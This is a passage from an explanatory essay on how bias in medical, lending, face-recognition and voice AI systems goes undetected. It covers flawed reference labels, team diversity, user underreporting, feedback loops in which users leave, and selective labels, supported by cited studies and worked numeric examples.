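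Azarbarzin's team also checked what happened to the participants later. Among Black participants, the heart-rate score was associated with heart disease or death in both studies, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association. That makes it less likely that the extra disturbances were harmless. Black participants could still differ in how far their oxygen really falls when breathing is disturbed, so blood samples during sleep would be needed to determine how much of the gap comes from the device.

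### Predicting cost instead of illness

A reference measurement can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this problem in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

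The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for consideration. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's own doctor decided.

Suppose white patients generate $2,500 in costs a year for each chronic condition, while Black patients generate $2,000 because they face more obstacles to getting care. For two patients with five conditions each, the algorithm predicts costs of $12,500 if the patient is white and $10,000 if the patient is Black. If the programme accepts everyone with predicted costs above $12,000, it takes the white patient and leaves out the Black patient, even though both predictions are correct. The Black patient would need more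 than six conditions to qualify.

The real results followed this pattern. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A developer who checked the predictions separately by race would have been reassured. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score. Their care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of conditions.

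At a given score, Black and white patients had about the same average cost, E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, white], but Black patients had more illness on average, E[illness | score, Black] > E[illness | score, white]. Both can be true whenever one group receives less care for the same illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms on the same kind of data with different targets. Among the highest-risk patients, 14.1% were Black when the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The highest-risk patients chosen by the second algorithm accounted for less of the future cost, 12.1% instead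 of 16.5%, so an insurer that cared only about spending would have had a reason to keep predicting cost.

Cost was an understandable choice because reducing spending was one purpose of the programme, sicker people cost more on average, and the rest of the industry predicted cost too. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect target, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses. If this undercounting affects Black patients more, the study understates how much sicker they were.

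Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health had been chosen from that same group.

### Labels from unequal care

Chest X-ray models learn from radiologists' reports, usually through software that turns each report into labels such as "pneumonia" or "no finding". In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on each of three large public collections and on all three combined (707,626 images). They measured how often a model labelled a sick patient "no finding".

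In the collection with the most information about patients, disease was missed more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. It was also missed more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In another collection, disease was missed more often in men and people over 80, but the test set had only 37 images labelled "no finding" from people over 80.

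The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. This looks like the face recognition case, where one group's scores were higher than another's but both were judged by the same threshold, so part of the gap may come from the threshold rather than a poorer ability to recognise disease. The comparison also depends on how common disease is in each group. Suppose 700 of 1,000 old patients are sick, and the model misses 15% of them, or 105, while correctly clearing 180 healthy ones. Of 1,000 young patients, 200 are sick, and the model misses 35% of them, or 70, while correctly clearing 720 healthy ones. A sick young patient is more than twice as likely to be missed as a sick old one, but a "no finding" result is wrong for only 9% of the young patients who get one, compared with 37% of the old. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the error rate among "no finding" results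 was often lower for women and the young because of such differences in how common disease was.

Errors in the labels may also hide part of the problem, so the true gaps could be larger than the measured ones. If radiologists had missed disease more often in Black patients, a model that repeated the mistake would have been marked correct for predicting "no finding". Nobody had checked whether the labelling software worked equally well on reports about different groups.

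Newer models still have such gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examines a type of model that learns by linking images with text. In its most diverse collection of chest X-rays, the rate of missed disease differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

Tests of medical language models can partly avoid relying on a reference measurement by changing only the description of the patient. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. Each case had 32 versions with identical clinical details, one without a social description and 31 that assigned the patient to different groups. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income. For some LGBTQIA+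 groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary.

If two cases differ only in the patient's group, a difference in the advice needs an explanation, whatever the right advice is. But this comparison can't catch advice that is equally wrong for everyone, or advice that is the same for two groups when it should differ. A model that gave men and women the same dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem would pass, although women need a lower dose.

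### Patients whom no label describes

Medical labels are often too coarse to show which patients a model fails. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The paper measures the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumothorax higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

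The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The model had apparently learned to recognise the tube, a shortcut that ordinary training encourages. Most patients without a drain have not been treated yet, and an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The model therefore did worst on the patients who most needed it, and the usual breakdowns by age, sex or race were not designed to reveal this.

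Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to look for such groups. First, a specialist can list the important types of case in advance and label the test images accordingly. These labels showed that a hip fracture model that found 98.1% of fractures overall found only 90.0% of subtle ones, though there were only 38 of these. Second, a specialist can look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how the team noticed the drains. Third, software can sort the test images into clusters. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few. On X-rays of limbs, clustering found almost nothing useful.

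Clustering can miss some errors, and better software may not fix this. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering usually groups images by the model's internal representation of them. Training tends to make a model discard details that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how the machine took the picture. If one of those details causes the errors, the representation may no longer contain the information needed to find those errors.

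### Images the system refused to read

A system can also fail a patient without making a recorded error. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) is a study of a Google system used in Thai clinics to look for eye damage from diabetes in photographs that nurses took. To avoid unreliable results, the system rejected unclear pictures, and in the first months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Some clinics had no room they could darken properly for the photographs.

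Refusing to read a bad picture is safer than declaring the patient healthy. But the clinic then had to send the patient to a specialist, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture, and that could mean another day of travel.

Accuracy figures usually leave out patients whose images the system rejects. Suppose a system finds 95% of disease in the images it accepts. If it rejects 5% of sick patients' images in a well-equipped clinic, it finds disease in about 90% of all sick patients. If it rejects 40% in a poorly equipped clinic, it finds disease in 57%. The published sensitivity would be 95% for both. To reveal the difference, a developer has to report the rejection rate for each group and clinic, and what happened to the people whose images the system rejected.

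### What approved products disclose

Buyers of medical AI can seldom check any of this from published documents. Few studies in Walston and colleagues' review reported results for each sex, and approval documents often don't describe who took part. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the approval documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not give their ages.

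Large trials can show how well AI works, but mainly for people like those who took part. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Because the researchers assigned women to the two methods at random, the trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading can work at least as well as the usual method in a Swedish screening programme.

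The trial provides much weaker evidence about groups of women who were rare in it. If a group made up 2% of participants and eight in every thousand of its women had cancer, each half of the trial would include about 1,060 women from the group, and only eight or nine of them would have cancer, far too few to compare the two methods. By the minimum-sensitivity formula, screening could in principle have missed every cancer in a group with less than about a fifth of the cancers while overall sensitivity stayed at 80.5%. Nothing suggests that this happened, and if the group's mammograms look like everyone else's, the benefit probably carries over.

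Repeating the trial elsewhere would bring back the problem of the reference measurement. Researchers learn which cancers the screening missed mainly when doctors diagnose them before the next round. Where women have poor access to doctors, more of the missed cancers stay undiagnosed for longer. Those cancers don't count as misses until they are diagnosed, so the screening looks more sensitive than it is.

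## Whether the make-up of the team matters

A common explanation for failures like these is that the people who built the system were too alike. The precise claim is that a team without members of a group is less likely to find a failure affecting that group than a similar team that has some. People often add that members of the group would write less biased code, but that claim needs separate evidence.

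A team member's background helps in this way only if the member encounters the failure, recognises that it affects other people too, has the standing to raise it, and gets the team to act. If each step has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.6^4, or about 13%. Even if someone is certain to encounter the failure, the chance rises only to 22%, so hiring members of the affected group achieves little where the later steps usually fail.

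### Meeting the failure

Joy Buolamwini encountered this kind of failure years before she co-wrote *Gender Shades*. She recalls in *When the Robot Doesn't See Dark Skin* that, as a college student, she programmed a robot whose face detection software could not detect her dark-skinned face, so she used her white roommate's face to finish the assignment.

Later, as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, she built a mirror that laid images such as a lion over the viewer's reflection. According to her account on Google Arts & Culture, the mirror detected her when she put on a white Halloween mask and lost her when she took it off. It worked almost instantly for her lighter-skinned colleagues. These comparisons gave her reason to suspect that the problem was skin colour rather than, say, a bad camera. But when she had to demonstrate the mirror, she "played it safe" and used a volunteer with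 lighter skin. Even someone who has encountered a failure twice and has a good idea of its cause may have reasons not to mention it.

One example can't establish the general claim. The story is well known because Buolamwini measured the problem and published the results. People who met the same failure and kept quiet left no record, and neither did teams of light-skinned developers who found it by testing varied photographs. Buolamwini also used the detection software but wasn't on the team that made it. Her case shows that someone from an affected group can notice what the makers missed or left alone without working for them.

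Many failures are invisible to the people they affect. A user notices when a voice assistant calls the wrong person, but an engineer with dark skin who tries on an oximeter can't tell from the reading that it is too high. A woman whose custody photograph comes up in a police search for somebody else may never find out. In these cases, a team member from the affected group is hardly more likely than anyone else to notice the failure, and a second measurement would be more useful.

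### Recognising a harm

The evidence is better for harms that depend on judgement, such as offensive text and images, because researchers can show the same material to different people. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) asked people to try to provoke a language model into producing hate speech or stereotypes about particular groups. Members of each group made half of the attempts targeting it. Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded.

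Members of the targeted group and outsiders judged the conversations differently. Members thought the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. Members were more likely to object when a conversation only alluded to the group, or when the stereotype was flattering.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison. The researchers recruited 637 people, spread evenly across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images along with their prompts. They then simulated small safety reviews in which a panel of five raters from one ethnic group and a panel of five from everyone else scored the same image. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about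 5 or 6%) that the other panel would probably have passed as safe.

The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues chose ones that earlier raters had disagreed on. Those raters were trained in safety policy, and they too missed many of the bias cases that the diverse raters saw. Nobody recorded their demographics, so it isn't clear whether their training or their backgrounds explain what they missed.

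People outside a group can see harm where members see none, as well as miss harm that members see. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 6,822 mostly machine-written posts about eight groups, with three raters from the group and three from outside it for each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Some of that is chance, since two sets of three raters from the same group would sometimes disagree too. But outsiders tended to overlook harm in posts about Asian people, while in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women they more often saw harm where members saw none. A moderation team without Black members might therefore also fail by removing posts that Black readers consider harmless.

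A team can be mixed by race and gender and still be culturally narrow. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) grouped raters' countries into cultural zones with similar values. In six datasets, a rater's zone helped predict safety ratings even after accounting for demographics such as age and gender. They estimate that collecting ratings without regard to culture would lead to roughly 10% of items being wrongly passed as safe. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight datasets included both raters' countries and their demographics, so most developers who rely on such data couldn't check for this effect.

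### Raising it and getting a response

There is much less evidence about what happens after someone recognises a failure. *Organization Matters* (2025) cites research finding that work on responsible AI often falls to marginalised employees, who do it as volunteers and rarely advance their careers by it. An employee who notices a problem therefore has a reason not to pursue it.

Practitioners tend to believe that diverse teams help. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes studied four AI teams at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The teams said diversity helped them identify bias. Practitioners in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) regard a homogeneous team as a warning sign, and say that diversity means more than demographics. These opinions come from people with relevant experience, but they aren't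 counts of failures found, and a team that values its diversity will probably credit it generously.

People who know about a failure don't always act on it. UK police chiefs knew about the errors for Black women when they went back to the lower threshold. A Black woman among the decision-makers might have argued against this, but she would not have added to what they knew from the test.

### An experiment with 400 programmers

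*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested whether members of under-represented groups write less biased code. The researchers asked about 400 programmers each to build a model that predicted people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical facts found in a job application. About 80% of the programmers were students at a machine learning bootcamp and the rest were freelancers. Each model made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew, about 8.2 million predictions in all. The researchers also altered only the gender in some applications to see whether the prediction changed.

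The trial randomly assigned each programmer to one of four groups. Its registration (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019) describes the skewed data as a "dataset of convenience", in which the selection of people fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | Baseline |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mostly from less random error and not from less bias |
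| Skewed | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting skewed samples | Less bias among those who understood the guide, but most didn't follow it and did worse than with the reminder alone |

Representative data mattered most, and about a third of its benefit came from programmers working harder when they had it. The researchers also varied the incentives within each group, for instance by setting students different pass marks and amounts of extra credit. Programmers with representative data responded more to these incentives.

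The programmers' demographics, including gender and minority status, had no detectable effect on how biased their code was. Those who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias did not write less biased code than the others either. VentureBeat, a technology news site, misinterpreted the findings and had to correct the headline and text of its report on the study.

The result is more informative about women, who were 29% of the programmers, than about Black and Latino programmers, who were about 5%. There were only around 20 Black and Latino programmers, or five in each of the four groups, so only a very large difference would have shown up. The researchers could assign the data at random, but not the programmers' gender or race, so women and men in the study may have differed in other ways. More importantly, everyone worked alone on predictions about strangers, so no programmer could come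 across a wrong prediction about herself, as Buolamwini did with the mirror, or tell a team about it. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that members of a group automatically write fairer code, but it provides very little evidence about the claim about finding failures.

One other finding does favour mixed teams. Programmers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially when both were men. If two programmers' errors each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error in the average of their predictions has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. If each is typically off by 10 points, the average is typically off by 9.5 points when the correlation is 0.8, but by only 7.7 when it is 0.2. Averaging across genders can therefore improve accuracy even if neither programmer is better than the other. But it can't remove a bias they share, so if both predict women's scores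 five points too low, the average will also be five points too low.

The same reasoning should apply to looking for failures, although Cowgill and colleagues did not test this. Suppose two testers each overlook half of a system's failures. Together they miss 50% if they overlook the same ones, but 25% if their oversights are independent. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a mixed team, and it doesn't assume that anyone is fairer or more observant than their colleagues.

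### Where the developers work

Face recognition provides some indirect evidence, because algorithms from different parts of the world make different errors. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, combined entries to an international competition into two systems, one made from eight Western algorithms and the other from five East Asian ones. An earlier abstract by Phillips and colleagues lists the Western countries as France, Germany and the United States, and the East Asian countries as China, Japan and Korea. The Western system recognised white faces more accurately than East Asian ones, and the East Asian system did the reverse.

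In a second comparison, both systems did better on white faces, but the difference was far larger for the Western system. Easier photographs of white people could explain why both systems did better on them, but they can't so easily explain why the difference was much larger for the Western system.

Grother and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2019 tests for NIST. Several algorithms developed in China did not produce the usual excess of false positives for East Asian faces, and sometimes had lower false positive rates for them than for white faces.

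Chinese engineers may notice errors on Chinese faces, but a company in Beijing probably also has more Chinese faces in its training data and in the tests it uses to choose a threshold, and more Chinese customers to complain. Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a stand-in for the training data, and say that they did not analyse causes. In Identity Week's *Fears over racial bias in face recognition systems*, Alice O'Toole, who worked on the 2011 study, also pointed to training data. To separate the explanations, someone would have to give similar teams in Beijing and Paris the same photographs to train and test on. The maths experiment came closest to this by assigning data at random, and there the data mattered much more than the programmers' backgrounds.

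Where a developer is based doesn't determine the result either. One of the search algorithms without a detectable gap came from the French company Idemia, which publicly described how it had achieved this.

### How much one colleague can do

The evidence for the claim is strongest at the second step, for harms that people have to judge, because members of a group do notice some harms that others miss. Members plausibly also encounter failures that happen in front of the user more often, but the support for this is mostly anecdotal. None of these studies tests the full claim, which would require comparing similar teams with and without members of a group and recording how long each took to find a failure.

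Even if the claim is right, no team can include every group. If a group makes up 2% of the people a company hires, a team of ten has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of including anyone from it. The team would need 35 people for an even chance. A team with one person from each of Rastogi and colleagues' 30 combinations would need at least 30 people, and could still leave out disabilities, religions and most languages.

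One person cannot speak for a whole group. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a person's judgement of a text as the sum of the general public's view, a shift shared by people with the same background, and a personal remainder. In its three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly reports that the most consistent predictors of toxicity ratings were people's attitudes to the particular post, such as whether they wanted it removed. Wanting a post removed is close to rating it toxic, but the result does suggest that knowing someone's group is of limited use in predicting their ratings.

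Group differences in opinion become visible when enough people answer. Suppose 50% of a group's members find a post offensive, compared with 40% of everyone else. The standard error of an average over n members is about 50/√n percentage points, which is 50 points for one member, 10 for 25 and 5 for 100. Since the real difference is 10 points, one colleague's opinion is almost useless as an estimate of the group's view. But one colleague is enough to reveal a failure that anyone can reproduce, such as a camera that can't detect that colleague's face.

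A company that wants the judgement of 100 members of a group will have to recruit them from outside, and these testers may provide much of what people hope to get from a diverse team. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people who had attended regional universities in South Korea, a group that many employers and acquaintances there look down on. The testers used their experience of discrimination to draw biased answers out of language models. Many of the effects on them were unpleasant, including stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but they also felt a greater sense of agency. Since all 20 belonged to the group, the study can't show whether outsiders would have found less bias.

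Recruiting testers from a group also depends on somebody thinking of that group. The Korean researchers knew about this stereotype, but a developer elsewhere who recruited testers by race, gender and age would probably not have asked where they went to university. An employee who had gone to one of these universities might have noticed the problem without anyone planning a test for it.

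## Why affected people do not report failures

If nobody on the team belongs to a group and nobody recruits testers from it, the developer has to learn from users when the system fails for that group. A user has to notice the failure, realise that the system caused it, know where to report it, be able to do so, and expect the report to help. Somebody at the company then has to believe the report. If any of these steps fails, the developer sees the same thing as if nothing had gone wrong.

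Suppose 90% of the people in group A who experience a failure notice it, 80% of those blame the system, 50% of those have a way to report it, and 30% of those think a report is worth the trouble. Then 10.8% of the people in group A who experience a failure report it (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the shares in group B are 50%, 50%, 30% and 20%, only 1.5% do. Group A's reporting rate is about seven times group B's, even though the groups differ by at most a factor of 1.8 at any one step.

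This can make the group with more failures look like the more satisfied one (the numbers are again invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Users who experience a failure | 4,750 (5%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Reporting rate | 10.8% | 1.5% |
| Reports | 513 | 15 |
| Reports per 1,000 users | 5.4 | 3.0 |

Failures are four times as common in group B, but the developer receives fewer reports per user from that group. Group B has 17% of the failures and 3% of the reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that a raw count of incidents does not separate how many people use a system, how often it harms them, and how likely anyone is to report the harm.

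They also give an example of how little individual reports can capture. They estimated how often chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. In a public database built from news reports, their software found 12 matching entries for 2025, which it estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Only six of the entries were about individual people, so almost all of the estimate came from the other six, including one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The estimate is very rough, but the individual stories that reached the news were evidently a tiny fraction of the total.

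Some people can't easily report a failure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or endangered children. Every account came from a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none from a child. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, are probably undercounted too, because they rarely involve a single event to report.

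Even a report that reaches the company may look like an isolated complaint. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports can reveal harms, but that someone has to combine them before a developer can act on them.

### Dialect speakers who blamed themselves

The survey by Liang and Wassink shows what people do instead of reporting failures. Between July 2023 and August 2025, they recruited 494 people through flyers, online advertisements, community centres and word of mouth. They kept the 215 who spoke one of the dialects under study and had answered nearly all the questions. Of these, 86 were in Atlanta, 61 on the Gulf Coast, 43 in Miami Beach and 25 in Tucson.

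These users almost certainly noticed when a voice assistant misunderstood them, but they were less sure whose fault it was. People can apparently know that a product wasn't made for them and still blame themselves when it fails. Just over half of these users (53.5%) said that voice technology didn't seem to take their cultural, ethnic or racial background into account, and 27.4% felt self-conscious about how they spoke to it. Someone in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." The Tucson speaker whose first thought was always "what am I doing wrong" also said that "it's really not your fault".

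Liang and Wassink connect this to Bhattacharyya and Berdahl's research on women of colour at work. Ambiguous experiences, such as being overlooked, tended to produce shame and self-blame, while clearer ones, such as being confused with someone else, tended to produce anger at the people responsible. A misheard command is usually ambiguous because the speaker might have mumbled.

When the technology failed, 82.8% of the respondents repeated themselves, 26.5% imitated the assistant's way of speaking, and 21.9% asked another person to operate the device. The questionnaire used outside Atlanta had more detailed options, and 71.3% of respondents there slowed down and 72.9% spoke louder. One Gulf Coast respondent used a "white voice" with Siri to get an immediate response.

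These workarounds probably make the failures harder for a company to find. If the third attempt succeeds, the usage log ends with a completed request. If the speaker switched accents to be understood, the company has also recorded an accent its system already understands instead of another example of the one it fails on.

About half of the respondents (49.8%) said they stopped using the technology. The share ranged from 36.1% on the Gulf Coast, where people expressed the most self-blame and were the most likely to carry on, to 80.0% in Tucson, where most respondents were Native American. It isn't clear how many had given up for good, because the questionnaire's wording, "I just stop using it", could also mean stopping for the moment, and all 215 respondents said they regularly used voice technology, as the survey required. That requirement excluded anyone who had already abandoned it completely,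 so the survey may understate how many people leave.

Unwillingness to help doesn't seem to be the main reason people don't report failures. When asked, 75.5% of respondents said they would provide voice samples or feedback to improve recognition of different dialects, and another 17.9% said they might. Nearly two-thirds said they would pay for a service that understood them better. But saying yes to a researcher is easier than finding a company's feedback form, so these figures don't show how many people would report a failure unprompted.

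The survey can't provide a reporting rate either, because its list of ways to deal with a failure did not include telling the company. Respondents could mention other methods in a text box, but many people won't think to add something that isn't listed. The sample of 215 people was also not random, so the percentages may not hold for everyone who speaks their dialects.

### When dissatisfied users leave

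People who stop using a product also stop supplying data to its developer. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model what happens when the developer keeps retraining on data from whoever remains. For each group,

λ(t + 1) = λ(t) × ν(R) + b

Here λ(t) is the group's number of users in round t, R is its error rate (or another measure of loss), ν(R) is the share of users who stay, and b is the number of new users who arrive each round. The share who stay falls as the error rate rises. In the simplest version, ν(R) = 1 − R, so 20% of the group's users leave when the error rate is 20%.

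One round might go like this:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Users now | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Users who leave | 450 | 200 |
| New users | 450 | 50 |
| Users in the next round | 9,000 | 850 |

The minority's share of users has fallen from 10% to 8.6%, and so has its share of the data for the next model. If that model's error rate for the minority rises to 25%, about 212 more minority users leave, 50 join, and the share falls to 7.1%.

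Even if the model never gets worse, the minority shrinks until as many users leave as join each round. At a 20% error rate and 50 new users a round, that happens at 250 users (50/0.2). By then, the average error rate across all users has fallen from 6.5% to 5.4%, although the product hasn't improved for anyone. The number of minority users who experience a failure each round has fallen from 200 to 50, so complaints from the group have probably fallen too. A developer could easily take both changes as signs of progress.

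Groups can become unequal even if they start out equal. Suppose a product has one adjustable setting. Half of its users want it at −1 and half at +1, and each person's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want. The average loss is lowest at 0, which treats both groups equally. If chance raises one group's share to 51%, the setting that minimizes average loss moves slightly towards that group, fewer of its members leave, and its share rises again. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the equal arrangement is unstable if the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). Under that rule, the larger group's lead initially grows by about 10% per round.

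They found the same pattern in a simulation with two equal groups and a model that sorted points into two classes. The model began with similar accuracy for both groups, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The task was demanding because the best model for one group alone was no better than chance for the other. When examples from one group help the other, as they did with chest X-rays of older and younger patients, a fall in one group's share of the data does much less damage, and the decline may never start.

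Evidence from real people is more limited. Hashimoto and colleagues had crowd workers copy tweets written in either African American or standard American English, using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of the two. They collected 1,000 responses about how satisfied people were and whether they would keep using the system, then simulated many rounds from these. With ordinary training, an estimated 70% of users of African American English would keep using the system, compared with 85% under a method that gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. That method made the results for standard English only slightly worse. It needs no group labels, but it can't easily distinguish a neglected group from noisy or malicious data.

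The researchers assigned the tweets, so the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect, and they only said whether they would leave. The experiment supports the idea that poor results discourage people from staying, but the shrinking over many rounds is still a simulation. Liang and Wassink cite a survey by Pospisil and colleagues in which about 76% of people who found voice assistants too much effort or worry said they would never use them again.

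People may also leave because they feel mistreated, regardless of the error rate. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models this by letting the share of people who stay depend on perceived mistreatment, or on how often a lender or employer rejects people. People can leave a voice assistant much more easily than a hospital's patient records or a police database.

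### Failures that the person cannot see

People can't report a failure they don't notice, however good the complaint form is, and people wrongly matched by a police face search often don't notice. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that, according to Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, UK police were not logging their use of these searches, so people could become suspects without realising why. Ministers had known about the software's bias since October 2024, and the government later asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. Complaints could hardly have answered that question, because the people affected would usually not have known about the searches.

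Patients may not report a model's mistake because they don't know about it. If a model wrongly labels a patient's X-ray "no finding", the patient receives good news and has no reason to question it. If the disease becomes obvious a year later, the patient may assume that it is new. A doctor would have to go back to the old image to find the mistake.

A rejected job applicant doesn't know whether the rejection was a mistake. Fair and unfair rejections may be worded identically, and applicants rarely learn how the employer treated others with similar qualifications. An applicant may suspect bias, but showing it requires comparing many applicants.

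### Outcomes that nobody observes

The organisation that rejected the applicant may not be able to see the mistake either. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a lender, who learns whether people repay only after lending to them, and an employer, who sees how well people work only after hiring them. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the system's decisions select which outcomes anyone can record.

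Suppose a lender's model gives people in group B scores that are too low. Both groups have 1,000 applicants, 800 of whom would repay a loan:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Applicants accepted | 700 | 200 |
| Accepted applicants who repay | 665 | 190 |
| Repayment rate in the lender's records | 95% | 95% |
| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | 135 | 610 |

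The lender has turned away 17% of the people in group A who would have repaid, and 76% of those in group B. Yet when the lender breaks down its repayment records by group, they are equally good for both. The lender accepts 70% of group A and 20% of group B, but it could attribute this gap to a real difference in who repays, and it would find nothing in the records to contradict this.

The lender is therefore much more likely to correct mistaken approvals than mistaken refusals. A loan to someone who defaults costs money and shows up in the accounts, but nothing records that a rejected applicant would have repaid. Retraining may not help. The obvious approach, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls naive, is to train only on people the previous model accepted, so the new model learns little about the kinds of people the old one rejected.

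Courts have the same difficulty with bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have turned up in court or committed another crime, which are the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of this problem in fields including diagnostic testing, child welfare and policing.

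Statistical corrections have limits. A lender could give extra weight to the few accepted applicants who resemble those it rejected, but this is impossible if it rejected every applicant of a certain kind. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard methods for correcting a skewed sample often fail in such cases, even if the records include everything that influenced the decision.

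Differences between decision-makers can provide some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one loan officer may accept an applicant whom another would reject. If applicants are assigned to officers more or less at random, the lenient officers' records give some idea of the outcomes missing from the strict officers' records. But this information disappears if every officer follows the same model's score.

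### How cities measured missing reports

Cities also face unequal reporting, because they depend on residents to tell them about potholes and fallen trees. If a neighbourhood sends in few reports, it may have few problems, or its residents may rarely report the problems they have. The city can't tell which from the number of reports alone.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate them by using duplicate reports. Somebody's initial report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there. If five more people report the same tree before an inspector comes, residents report such problems often. If nobody else does in the same time, they probably report them rarely. The estimated rate is

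λ = (number of repeat reports) / (total time from the initial reports to the inspections)

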